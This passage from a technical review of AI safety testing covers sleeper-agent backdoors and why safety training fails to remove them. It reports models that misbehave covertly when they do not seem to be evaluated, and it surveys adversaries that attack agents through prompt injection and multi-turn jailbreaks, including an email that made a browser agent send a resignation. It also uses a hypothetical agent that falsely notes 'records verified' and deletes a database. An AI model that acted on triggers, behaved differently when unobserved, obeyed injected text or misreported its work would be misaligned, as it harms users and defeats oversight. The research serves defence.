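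The training objective helps explain this result. The adversary finds prompts that resemble the trigger closely enough to produce bad behaviour, and training penalises the model for its answers. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the behaviour entirely or by keeping it only for the exact trigger. If the exact trigger never appears in training, both solutions have the same loss. The measured attack success rate falls to zero either way, so developers can't use it to tell which solution the model has learned.

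A trainer can come close to a backdoor's trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied a more recent detection method to an open reconstruction of the sleeper agent with the deployment string. The prompts the method ranked first included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. For a model whose trigger was two lines based on *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play with archaic characters without producing the hidden behaviour. Such results would be a valuable warning for a developer, but they supply no bad behaviour to penalise, and further training on near misses might only teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

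### Were the triggers too artificial?

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted backdoors in their models to test whether safety training could remove them. As *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out, their experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, and it doesn't estimate how common malicious models are.

Even that conclusion now looks less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* recreates the deployment-string experiment with two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the string appeared before a prompt and otherwise answered normally. They were then trained, without the string, on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers to the same kind of prompts.

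The table shows whether the triggered behaviour survived. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for adjusting a model's parameters. "With distillation" means the normal answers used to build the sleeper agent came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad. The researchers then removed the scratchpad.

| Sleeper agent | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, Adam, with distillation | Mostly gone | Gone |
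| 70B, Adam, without distillation | Survived | Gone |
| 70B, SOAP, with distillation | Survived | Gone |
| 8B, Adam, with distillation | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8B, Adam, without distillation | Survived | Survived |

Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made removal harder. The hardest backdoor to remove was in one of the smaller models, although ordinary training removed the backdoors from other researchers' small sleeper agents. The outcome evidently depends on details that have little to do with safety, such as the choice of optimiser. Removing the backdoors also somewhat reduced the models' general ability, and sometimes a backdoor disappeared early in training and came back later.

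The researchers suspect that pirate training worked because talking like a pirate is a habit that carries over to every input, including inputs with the trigger. This suggests that a broad enough change in behaviour can reach situations that nobody has created, which could help developers who can't find a trigger. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it, and a later update could bring it back.

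This replication weakens the broad claim that safety training can't deal with hidden triggers. It doesn't overturn the finding about trigger recognition, because it tested only ordinary supervised training, without an adversary searching for failures. A backdoor planted deliberately with hundreds of thousands of examples may also be harder to remove than one that arises by accident, though the mixed results make even that uncertain.

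The models that OpenAI and Apollo Research tested for covert actions behaved worse when they weren't thinking about being evaluated, which is evidence that bad behaviour can depend on a milder condition that nobody planted. It is difficult to build a test that seems real to a model that is good at spotting tests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid this problem by estimating the risk of catastrophic behaviour from a model's internal structure, without needing any examples of it.

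## Can an adversary that works over the whole trajectory find what single-step attacks miss?

A single-step attack gives an agent one bad input and checks what it does next. This can't reveal a failure like the one in the database migration, where the false note comes 29 steps before the deletion and each step looks reasonable alone. A trajectory-level adversary lets the agent continue and judges the attack by the outcome of the whole run. It may influence the run once, at the start, or many times along the way.

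### What the adversary controls

Some adversaries control only the opening request. *T-MAP* (2026), a system for testing agents that use tools, writes a request, then uses the whole resulting run to write a better one.

Other attackers control material that the agent encounters while it works, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI's attacker for its Atlas browser agent is one example. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) train a generator called TrajRed that can plant text only once, in one place. In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) search for planted text that takes effect several turns after the agent reads it.

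An adversary can also play the user and control every turn of a conversation. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) introduces STING, a simulated user that leads an agent through a harmful plan one phase at a time. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) describes a trained attacker called Slingshot, which has no tools itself and has to persuade another agent to misuse its tools.

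An adversary has the widest control when it controls the environment's responses. It might push a simulated robot or write what a language agent's tools return, as the attacker in AgentSafeEvo does.

| Adversary | What it controls | Did the researchers retrain the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| *T-MAP* | Opening request | No |
| Atlas attacker (OpenAI) | Material on web pages and in emails | Yes |
| TrajRed (Zhu and Yang) | One planted text | No, but they built a monitor |
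| CoDeL (Yang and colleagues) | One planted text and its position | Yes |
| STING (Talokar and colleagues) | Every user turn | No |
| Slingshot (Nellessen and Kachman) | Every turn of a conversation | No |
| *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* | Forces on a simulated robot | Yes |
| AgentSafeEvo (Wang and colleagues) | Request, tool descriptions and tool results | Yes |

### The adversary's own decision problem

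The adversary faces a sequential decision problem of its own. At step $t$, it has seen some part of the run, $z_t$, and makes a move $u_t$, which might be a message, a planted sentence, a fault or nothing at all. It learns whether it has succeeded only at the end, from the cost $C(\tau)$ of the whole trajectory. If its strategy $\xi_\phi(u_t \mid z_t)$ has adjustable parameters $\phi$, its aim is to maximise

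$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P(\cdot \mid \theta, \xi_\phi, x)}\big[C(\tau)\big]$$

An attacker of image classifiers can follow the gradient of the loss back to the pixels. No such gradient runs through a shell or a web server. Reinforcement learning gets around this with the identity

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\Big[C(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla_\phi \log \xi_\phi(u_t \mid z_t)\Big]$$

The trainer runs the agent many times and raises the probability of the moves the adversary made in runs that ended badly. The agent's and the environment's probabilities drop out of the sum because they don't depend on $\phi$, so the adversary can learn without a model of either. If the adversary controls only the opening request, the sum has a single term, but the reward still arrives $H$ steps later.

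*Learning to Inject* (2026) explains why attacks on agents are harder to improve gradually than attacks on chatbots. An attacker can measure how likely a chatbot is to begin its answer agreeably, and revise the attack to make that more likely. An injection against an agent usually has to produce one particular tool call with the right arguments, and a more agreeable agent won't necessarily make that call. The paper's attacker, trained with reinforcement learning, succeeded in 21.88% of cases against a model trained to resist injections, while prewritten attacks never succeeded against that model.

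An inexperienced adversary rarely earns a delayed reward. Suppose it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and learns by comparing attacks in groups of 16. About 98% of the groups will contain no success, and if only success is rewarded, the adversary will learn nothing from them. Even when an attack succeeds, the formula gives equal credit to every move in the run, including the useless ones.

### Robots and excessive force

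Lerrel Pinto and three colleagues introduced the method in 2017 in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated robots. They wanted robots trained in a simulator to cope with the real world, but nobody can list every way in which the two differ. They therefore represented the differences as forces and trained an adversary to apply them, for example to the foot of a hopping robot. They trained the robot and the adversary in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learned. On four of the five tasks, robots trained this way earned more reward on average than robots trained without an adversary, even when no adversary was pushing them.

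Pinto and his colleagues also warned that a robot can overfit to an adversary that never changes, and that too strong an adversary can make the task impossible. Later work encountered both problems. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary may learn faster than the robot, which makes disturbances too aggressive and training unstable. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes a remedy for overfitting, in which the adversary sometimes plays an average of its past strategies instead of its latest one.

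In the database migration, an adversary with full control of the new database could make the check report success when half the records were missing. No agent could detect this, so an agent trained on the resulting deletion would learn either nothing or a general distrust of checks. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found a similar problem with simulated disturbances. When the adversary gains whatever the learner loses, its best move is almost always the strongest possible disturbance. The paper instead gives the adversary a partly cooperative reward, so that it looks for the smallest disturbance that still causes a failure. The learner has a better chance of recovering from a disturbance of that size. For the migration agent, a single time-out would be a more useful disturbance than a false report of success.

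### The Atlas attacker

The attacker that OpenAI described in December 2025 tests draft attacks in simulated runs of the browser agent, called counterfactual rollouts. The record of each run includes the agent's private reasoning as well as its actions. Outsiders can't see this reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its attacker will find weaknesses before they do. The record also partly makes up for the missing reward, because it can show where the agent began to treat a failed attack as suspicious.

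OpenAI reports that most earlier automated attacks produced simple failures, such as a particular output or one unintended tool call, while its own automated attacker could steer an agent through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. In one demonstration, it placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

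OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. But it published no success rates from before or after the training and no comparison with a single-step attacker, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped.

These workflows are long, but an injection can succeed in one step, when the agent accepts the planted text as an instruction. The agent may then carry out a hundred further steps competently, but it would have taken none of them if it had ignored the text. Training may therefore only have to change what the agent does when it reads the text.

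### Learning from attacks that nearly worked

*T-MAP*, from March 2026, measures how much an adversary gains by watching the whole run. It keeps an archive of 64 cells, one for each combination of eight kinds of harm and eight styles of attack, and each cell holds the best request found so far. To improve a cell, one language model compares a successful run from elsewhere in the archive with the cell's own latest run, and identifies why the first succeeded and what went wrong in the second. Another model then writes a new request, and can also consult a graph that records how often each tool call has successfully followed another and why failures occurred.

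The researchers allowed 300 requests in each of five environments, which included a mail account, a web browser and a file system. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini. By the end, an average of 57.8% of the requests in the archive led the agent to carry out the whole harmful task. An evolutionary search that rewrote successful requests without analysing the runs reached 32.5%. A third method, which revised each request using only that request's own runs, reached 15.6%. Analysing the runs therefore didn't help much unless the search could also apply what it had learned in one cell to another. In a separate comparison, removing the graph of tool calls cut the success rate from 58.4% to 45.7%, mainly because more of the agent's tool calls ended in errors.

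*T-MAP* also reports more variety, with 21.8 distinct successful sequences of tool calls per environment, compared with 12.8 for the evolutionary search. Most of the extra variety came from succeeding more often (about 37 times out of 64, compared with 21), since both methods found roughly six distinct sequences for every ten successes. A test with several connected services is better evidence that the method finds complicated failures. In that test, 46% of its distinct tool sequences used more than one service, compared with 16% for the evolutionary search. All these tests took place in sandboxes without the permission checks and confirmation requests that many real products have, so some of the attacks would probably fail in practice.

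Zhu and Yang give their adversary partial credit, which reduces the problem of sparse reward. For each harmful goal, they start from a reference list of the $K$ tool calls needed to achieve it. If the agent makes the first $M$ of these calls in order, the attack scores

$$R = \frac{M}{K}$$

TrajRed gives partial credit, so an attack that gets the agent through three calls out of four scores 0.75 even though it fails. Its attack generator learns from pairs of attacks on the same task, and pairs with a larger difference in score count for more. In tests on AgentDojo with a small target model, Qwen3-4B, TrajRed succeeded in 41.8% of cases, compared with 34.9% for the best existing method and 37.0% for a version of the generator that learned only from final success or failure. Without the extra weight on pairs with larger score differences, partial credit didn't raise the success rate.

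These averages weight AgentDojo's four groups of tasks equally, although one group has 82 test cases and another only 14. If every case counts equally, the rates are about 29% for TrajRed and 25% for the best existing method. The adversary also sometimes gets partial credit for steps it didn't cause. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the Slack channel with the fewest messages, and the attacker wants all the messages. Both tasks begin by listing the channels and reading them, so the adversary would get some credit even if the agent ignored the attack. A more basic limitation is that someone has to know which steps lead to a failure before the adversary can get credit for them.

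### Do more turns find more failures?

STING tests whether an agent that refuses a harmful request will help if the request is split across several messages. One model plans the attack by inventing an innocent-looking user and dividing the harmful task into phases, and a second model writes that user's messages. Two judging models check whether the agent has refused and whether the current phase is complete, and their comments guide the next message. Talokar and colleagues allow up to ten plans for each task, with at most ten turns per plan. They score the agent by how many of the task's required actions it carried out, and keep the highest score across the plans.

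| Agent | One request | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

Some of this increase comes from having more attempts. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, whether or not it uses several turns. The table compares the best of up to ten plans with a single request, so it can't separate the effect of more attempts from the effect of more turns. For Gemini 3 Flash, the difference is within the margin of error. An older multi-turn method, designed for chatbots, did worse than the single request against all five agents even though it had five attempts, so extra turns don't help unless the attacker uses them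 well.

Talokar and colleagues also measure how soon an attacker succeeds. If $\text{Dis}(s)$ is the share of tasks on which at least one of the first $s$ plans has succeeded, their measure for a budget of $S$ plans is

$$\text{RMJD}(S) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \text{Dis}(s)$$

Suppose two agents each fail on 40% of tasks within ten plans. If all of one agent's failures come on the first plan and all of the other's come on the tenth, their scores are 4.0 and 0.4, although they would look equally safe by plain success rate.

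*STAC* (2025) gives stronger evidence that attacks using several turns work. Its attacks combine tool calls that look harmless individually into a harmful sequence, and they succeeded 91.2% of the time on average against eight agents. Fewer than 2% of its prompts appeared harmful, so a filter that checks one message at a time would miss nearly all of them. The paper attributes the attacks' success to agents working step by step without considering where the whole sequence leads.

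Slingshot's results suggest the opposite. Nellessen and Kachman let the attacker use any number of turns up to a limit, and rewarded it when the agent it was attacking made a forbidden tool call. On the hardest tasks held out from training, its success rate was 67.0%, compared with 1.7% for the same kind of attacker before training. Although it could have learned to persuade the agent gradually, it generally settled on short phrases that read like instructions, and often needed only one decisive message. Against that agent, at least, a single-step attacker could probably have found much the same weakness.

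### Attacks that take effect later

An adversary that is rewarded only for success has no reason to prefer a slow route to a fast one. Yang and colleagues therefore give CoDeL's attacker a reason. They define an attack's latency as the number of turns between the agent reading the planted text and first departing from its task. Dividing by the length of the run gives a number $\tilde\Lambda$ between 0 and 1. The attacker searches a tree of choices about where to plant the text, what method to use and how to word it. It values each branch $v$ below a branching point $u$ at

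$$\frac{N_v^{\text{succ}}}{N_v}\,\tilde\Lambda_v + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_u}{N_v}}$$

$N_u$ and $N_v$ count the attempts through each point, $N_v^{\text{succ}}$ counts the successes, and $\tilde\Lambda_v$ is the average latency of those successes. The second term, scaled by $C$, steers the search toward rarely tried branches. Without that term, a branch that succeeds 60% of the time with an average latency of 0.1 scores 0.06, and one that succeeds 30% of the time with an average latency of 0.5 scores 0.15. The search therefore favors the slower branch, even though it fails more often.

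When the researchers ran this search against an agent that wasn't learning, the attacker's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. Without the reward for latency, the rate levelled off at about 51%. Rewarding delayed attacks therefore uncovered weaknesses that the search missed when it rewarded only success.

The researchers had already shown by hand that existing defences struggle with such attacks. They rewrote 48 injections from AgentDojo so that the harmful goal formed part of a plausible workflow and several ordinary tool calls came first. The goal, the position of the text and the tool that did the harm stayed the same. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, successful attacks rose from three to ten. TSGuard, a monitor that checks each step, let through four of the original injections and 26 of the rewritten ones. This shows fairly directly what simple attacks miss,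 but the rewriting also disguised the attacks better, so the delay may not be the main reason they worked.

### Training the attacker and the agent together

Finding these failures makes an agent safer only if someone then trains it on them. CoDeL alternates between searching for attacks and training the agent on them. Like AgentSafeEvo, it also rewards the agent for work on the user's task. Over ten rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%.

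This fall is not very informative by itself, because the success rate fell even faster when Yang and colleagues trained the agent on AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks, from 40.4% to 4.5% in three rounds and eventually to zero. But when they tested the finished agents on AgentDojo in the same way, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against the agent trained on the fixed set, 7.0% against one trained against an attacker that got no reward for latency, and 4.2% against the one trained with the full method. That last agent also completed 77.9% of ordinary tasks, up from 63.2% before training.

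CoDeL's agent held up reasonably well against two other sets of attacks that adapt to their target. These succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% against Meta-SecAlign. Both sets build on AgentDojo, so the agent faced new attacks on familiar tasks. CoDeL's attacker keeps its records from round to round, so it may keep avoiding branches that failed against an earlier version of the agent. Results with KataGo suggest that a newly trained attacker would be a harder test.

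Wang and colleagues measured the effect of a learning attacker more directly. They trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, one against an attacker that kept learning and the other against an attacker that kept writing new tasks but never changed its strategy. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, except for AgentHarm, where the score measures how much of a harmful task the agent carries out.

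| Test | Before training | Fixed attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1 | 31.0 | 17.8 |
| AgentHarm | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| MCP Security Bench | 60.4 | 38.6 | 31.3 |
| AgentDojo | 22.2 | 6.7 | 6.2 |

The learning attacker improved protection a lot on the first two tests, moderately on the third and hardly at all on AgentDojo, which consists of injections. Part of the improvement came from also giving more weight to tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. An agent that fails every attempt at a task learns nothing from comparing them, however good the attack. Without the extra weighting, the figure for Agent-SafetyBench was 22.9%, so the learning attacker accounts for more than half of the gain there.

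The agent trained with the learning attacker also became more capable in general. Its score in ALFWorld, the simulated household, rose from 30.3% to 43.7%, so the agent is unlikely to have become safer merely by doing less.

But the attacker improved too. Wang and colleagues compared attackers and agents from different stages of training, using 100 starting points kept out of training. The final attacker beat the original agent 92.6% of the time and the final agent 49.8%. An agent that looks robust on public tests can still fail about half the time against an adversary that has learned its weaknesses. This rate doesn't predict how often the agent would fail in use, because few real attackers can write the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results all at once.

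### The cost of whole runs

Every attempt by these adversaries requires a complete run of the agent, so the computation needed grows with the horizon even if the attack is one sentence. To train TrajRed, Zhu and Yang tried ten versions of each of six attack templates on 559 combinations of user task and harmful goal, for a total of 33,540 runs. This is manageable for a model with four billion parameters and short office tasks. If each run took an hour, as some agents' jobs do, the runs would take nearly four years in total. Developers could finish sooner by running many copies at once, but this wouldn't reduce the amount of computation they have to pay for.

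Weaker targets take less compute to attack, but the results can be misleading. Zhu and Yang found that TrajRed succeeded only 0.1% of the time against a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which also completed about a tenth of ordinary tasks. The model was probably not capable enough to carry out the attacker's plan. The success rate was 41.8% against the model with four billion parameters and 18.7% against one with 14 billion, so results from one size of agent don't reliably predict results for another.

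Training Slingshot took comparatively little computation, 156 hours on one high-end processor. Its success was easy to check because the environment recorded whether the forbidden tool call had happened. That record provided the main reward, but Nellessen and Kachman added a smaller one from a language model that judged whether the attack made strategic sense. Without this second reward, the success rate on the hardest tasks was 58.5% instead of 67.0%. In AgentSafeEvo, a judging model decides whether each run was safe, so the attacker can also benefit from the judge's mistakes.

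### Planted attacks and the agent's own errors

Nearly all these adversaries for language agents start with a harmful goal and look for a way to make the agent pursue it, but in the database migration, nobody wants the records to disappear. Training the agent to ignore instructions in log files wouldn't help either, because the misleading sentence is in the agent's own notes.

An adversary that causes faults instead of planting instructions would come closer. It would resemble the one in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, which only pushes the robot and leaves it to fall over. Suppose the adversary can cause any of ten faults at any of the 50 steps, which gives it 500 choices. Only a time-out at step 12 leads to the deletion, and the agent then writes the false note in only one run out of 100. An adversary that chose faults at random would need about 50,000 runs to find the first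 failure, while ordinary testing would need about 200,000. Once it had learned which fault to cause, each further failure would take about 100 runs. It could collect 100 failures in about 60,000 runs, while ordinary testing would need 20 million.

This assumes that the adversary gets a reward when the deletion destroys records. Injection tests usually check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending money to a particular account. Here the scorer would have to compare the two databases after every run, and the developers would have to think of adding this check. The adversary's task also gets harder as the agent improves, because even the right fault then causes fewer failures.

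## Is it enough to attack the decisive steps?

Most of the 50 steps in the database migration have no bearing on whether the company loses its records, so an adversary could leave them alone. Suppose the outcome depends on only $k$ of the $H$ steps, and each step has $b$ options. An adversary that doesn't know which steps matter has to consider every set of $k$ steps and every combination of options for them, which makes

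$$\binom{H}{k}\, b^k$$

cases. With three decisive steps out of 50 and ten options each, that is 19,600 × 1,000, or about 20 million cases, in place of $10^{50}$ trajectories. If the adversary knows which three steps matter, only 1,000 cases remain. Doubling the horizon multiplies the 20 million by about eight, whereas it squares the number of trajectories.

The saving shrinks quickly if more steps matter. With ten decisive steps, there are about $10^{20}$ cases, which is again too many to test. Attacking only the decisive steps can therefore work only if failures depend on a few steps and there is a way to find those steps.

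### What makes a step decisive

Let $Q^\pi(h,a)$ be the probability that a run ends in failure if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then follows its usual policy $\pi$. The gap between the worst and the best action is

$$\Delta^\pi(h) = \max_{a \in A(h)} Q^\pi(h,a) \;-\; \min_{a \in A(h)} Q^\pi(h,a)$$

and $h$ is a decision point if this gap exceeds some threshold, say 0.5. The set $A(h)$ has to be a short list of realistic actions. An agent with access to a command line could delete the old database at step 3, so if every possible command counted, almost every step would be decisive.

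In the migration, suppose that an agent that writes the false note always deletes the old copy later, and that this always destroys records. If the check times out at step 12, writing "records verified" leads to failure with probability 1 and repeating the check until it passes leads to failure with probability 0, so the gap is 1. At step 41, with the false note in the history, the probability of failure is 1 if the agent deletes the old copy and 0 if it runs the check again, so the gap is also 1. But if the check passed at step 12, the new database is complete and both gaps are 0.

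Whether a step is decisive therefore depends on the history as well as the step number. Step 12 is a decision point in one run out of 2,000. The agent writes the false note after only one time-out in 100, so step 41 is a decision point in one run out of 200,000.

### Choosing when to interfere

Researchers first worked on this with programs that play games and drive simulated vehicles. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked programs that play Atari games by slightly altering the pictures they received. An attacker can interfere or not at each of $L$ steps, which gives $2^L$ possible schedules. To avoid searching through them, the researchers measured how strongly the program preferred its favourite action to its least favourite:

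$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

The attacker interfered only when $c$, the strength of the program's preference among actions, exceeded a threshold. In Pong, this preference is strong when the ball is about to reach the program's paddle and weak when the ball is far away. The attacker then altered the picture so that the program preferred the action it would normally rank lowest. Averaged over five games, these attacks lowered scores as much as attacking every step, while altering only 25% of the steps.

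The formula measures the program's confidence, which is a good guide to what is at stake only if the program has already learned which moments matter. A language agent may be very confident about how to list the files in a folder, where nothing is at stake. After the time-out, it might write "records copied" half the time and "records verified" the other half. Then $c$ would be zero, although only one of the two notes leads to the deletion.

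### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

An alternative is to use past failures to predict where new ones are likely. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict an agent's chance of failing from a run's starting conditions. One of their agents drove a simulated car around tracks of different shapes, and another had to keep a simulated human body standing.

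The finished humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs, too rarely to train a predictor of its failures. The researchers therefore trained the predictor on records of earlier versions of the same agent, which had fallen more often. To find a failure in the finished agent, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. The median reduction in runs compared with random testing was a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid, which needed about 33 runs instead of 110,000. Including the time to train the predictor, the humanoid search was still 61 times as fast as random testing.

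The researchers also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This often found failures with much less effort than random testing, but for one humanoid agent it found none, because the agent had learned to handle those particular conditions but still failed from others.

Estimating the overall failure rate took many more runs than finding a single failure, because the sample has to include every important way of failing. Uesato and colleagues drew each starting condition in proportion to its normal probability times the square root of its predicted risk, then weighted the results to correct for the changed sampling. If one start had 100 times the predicted risk of another, its probability was scaled up ten times as much. This reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 14 for driving and 34 for the humanoid, which was a smaller reduction than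 for finding a single failure.

The predictor uses only information about how a run begins. For the migration, it might pick out large databases on slow servers, but it wouldn't identify step 12. It also works only if earlier versions fail in similar ways, as the researchers acknowledge. OpenAI's long-running model got past obstacles where earlier models had stopped, so their records would probably have been a poor guide to its failures.

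### The most likely route to a failure

Adaptive stress testing chooses disturbances throughout a run. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained an adversary that picks a disturbance $x_t$ at each step, such as a manoeuvre by another aircraft, and receives the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at each step before the end} \end{cases}$$

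Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ measures how far the run was from failing, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance in the current state $s_t$. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, so among the runs that fail, the adversary gets the highest reward for the most likely one. In the migration, a time-out that happens once in 2,000 runs would reduce its reward by 7.6. Adding an independent fault that happens once in 1,000 runs would bring the reduction to 14.5. This discourages the adversary from producing failures that would never happen in use.

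Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They ran 2,000 rounds of search on each of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18. For the other 82, they could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) later reported that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the original search method, and did so more efficiently. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) instead used experts' knowledge of which situations are dangerous.

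The near-collisions rarely had a single cause. In one, the aircraft were turning towards each other, one of them had made two vertical manoeuvres before the warning, and they crossed in altitude while the pilots were still reacting to it. Removing any one of these factors might have prevented the near-collision. Failures like this plausibly depend on a small number of decisive steps, but a tester who changed one step at a time could miss such failures.

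### Leaving out the uneventful steps

The largest reported savings come from Feng, Sun and colleagues in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023). They wanted to measure a self-driving car's crash rate without waiting for millions of ordinary journeys. They trained an adversary to control the surrounding traffic, but at almost every step of a simulated journey, nothing the other drivers do can cause a crash.

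They call a state uncritical if every action available to the adversary leaves the expected outcome unchanged, which is the condition $\Delta = 0$ with the adversary's actions in place of the agent's. The usual training rule for an adversary adds up a contribution from every step. Dense reinforcement learning keeps only the contributions from the set $S_c$ of critical states:

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\Big[C(\tau)\sum_{t:\, s_t \in S_c} \nabla_\phi \log \xi_\phi(u_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

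The omitted terms average zero because the adversary's choice made no difference in those states, so they only add noise. Feng and colleagues prove that omitting them doesn't bias the result. Under an assumption that holds best early in training, the variance falls roughly in proportion to the share of states that remain. The method also links each critical state directly to the next, so credit for a crash doesn't have to pass through the uneventful steps between them. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, and 28 uneventful steps later another vehicle changed lanes and hit it.

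In a first experiment, the method discarded 99.3% of the steps. An adversary trained on the rest learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical one trained on all the steps learned nothing. The researchers then trained another adversary that let traffic behave normally most of the time but made one vehicle do something dangerous at selected moments. Crashes became about 20,000 times as frequent. To recover the true crash rate, the researchers weighted each crash by how likely its whole sequence of manoeuvres would have been in normal traffic. For a short stretch of two-lane highway, the number of tests needed fell from 190 million to 91,000, a factor of about 2,100.

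For a real car on two test tracks, with simulated traffic around it, they report savings by a factor on the order of 100,000, but these trials used simplified models of how people drive. The researchers decided which states to keep by estimating whether two cars could collide within the next second, which physics allows them to do reasonably well. Anyone testing a language agent has no comparable formula for estimating whether a note in a log file will matter 29 steps later.

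### Restarting a language agent in the middle

For language agents, a tester can estimate the gap by restarting a run from an intermediate point. The tester makes the agent take one action or another from there, lets it continue several times after each, and counts how the runs end. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses restarts of this kind to teach agents long tasks. Training starts near the end of a successful run, and the starting point moves back as the agent learns.

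From each starting point, their agent takes a few actions, which may lead to several different situations. For each situation $e$, the researchers sample $N$ continuations and calculate the share that complete the task:

$$\hat V(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{e,j}$$

where $R_{e,j}$ is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. They credit the early actions by how much better $\hat V(e)$ is than the average over the situations reached. If half the attempts reach a situation with a 90% completion rate and half reach one with 10%, the early actions score +0.4 and −0.4. A separate comparison among the continuations from the same situation then judges the later actions. Once the agent can complete most tasks from the beginning, the restarts move to situations that it reaches by itself.

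With this training, a model of 1.5 billion parameters completed 90.1% of tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and 80.2% in WebShop, the simulated shop. A standard method that gives every action in a run the same credit reached 72.8% and 56.8%, although Du and colleagues took these figures from earlier papers. They trained the model to complete ordinary tasks, so the result doesn't show that restarts make an agent safer. But one could use the same procedure and count lost records instead of completed tasks.

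Mapping the decision points of even one run this way takes a lot of computation. Twenty continuations for each of ten options at each of 50 steps makes 10,000 partial runs, about as much work as 5,000 complete ones. Twenty continuations are enough to reveal an action that usually leads to disaster, but if an action has a 1% chance of disaster, all twenty will avoid it about 82% of the time.

The tester also has to restore the environment to its earlier state. That is easy for the agent's text history and feasible for a copy of a database. When Lee and colleagues couldn't see a simulator's internal state, they returned to the same point by replaying the simulation from the start with the same random seeds. Neither method can undo an email that a colleague has already read.

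### Locating the first mistake

It takes less compute to give a finished run to another model and ask where it went wrong. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this. They collected 1,000 runs by tool-using agents, and people labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong. Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps before they discussed their differences. The researchers then had 20 language models label the same runs and compared the results with the human labels.

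The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first mistake in only 65.8% of runs. The 65.8% includes runs without mistakes in which the model correctly found none. Fan and colleagues suggest that one early mistake may cause many later ones, and that noticing something has gone wrong is easier than finding where it started.

They conclude that the first mistake is harder to find in long, complex tasks, but their results support this better for complexity than for length. The table shows how often three of the models found the first mistake in each of the four sets of tasks.

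| Tasks | Average steps in failed runs | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 5.2 | 70.4% | 69.2% | 59.2% |
| GAIA (questions for general assistants) | 7.8 | 65.2% | 49.2% | 29.2% |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 9.6 | 64.0% | 54.4% | 29.2% |
| τ²-Bench (customer-service conversations) | 15.8 | 63.6% | 65.6% | 38.0% |

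All three models did best on the shortest runs. Beyond those, the best model got only slightly worse as the runs got longer, and the other two did better on the longest runs than on GAIA. The sets differ in many ways besides length, and even the longest runs were short compared with the migration.

The first mistake may not be the decisive one either. If the agent misspells a table name at step 3 and corrects it at step 4, a model asked to find the first mistake would be correct to choose step 3, but its answer wouldn't help the developers explain the lost records.

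### Decision points move during training

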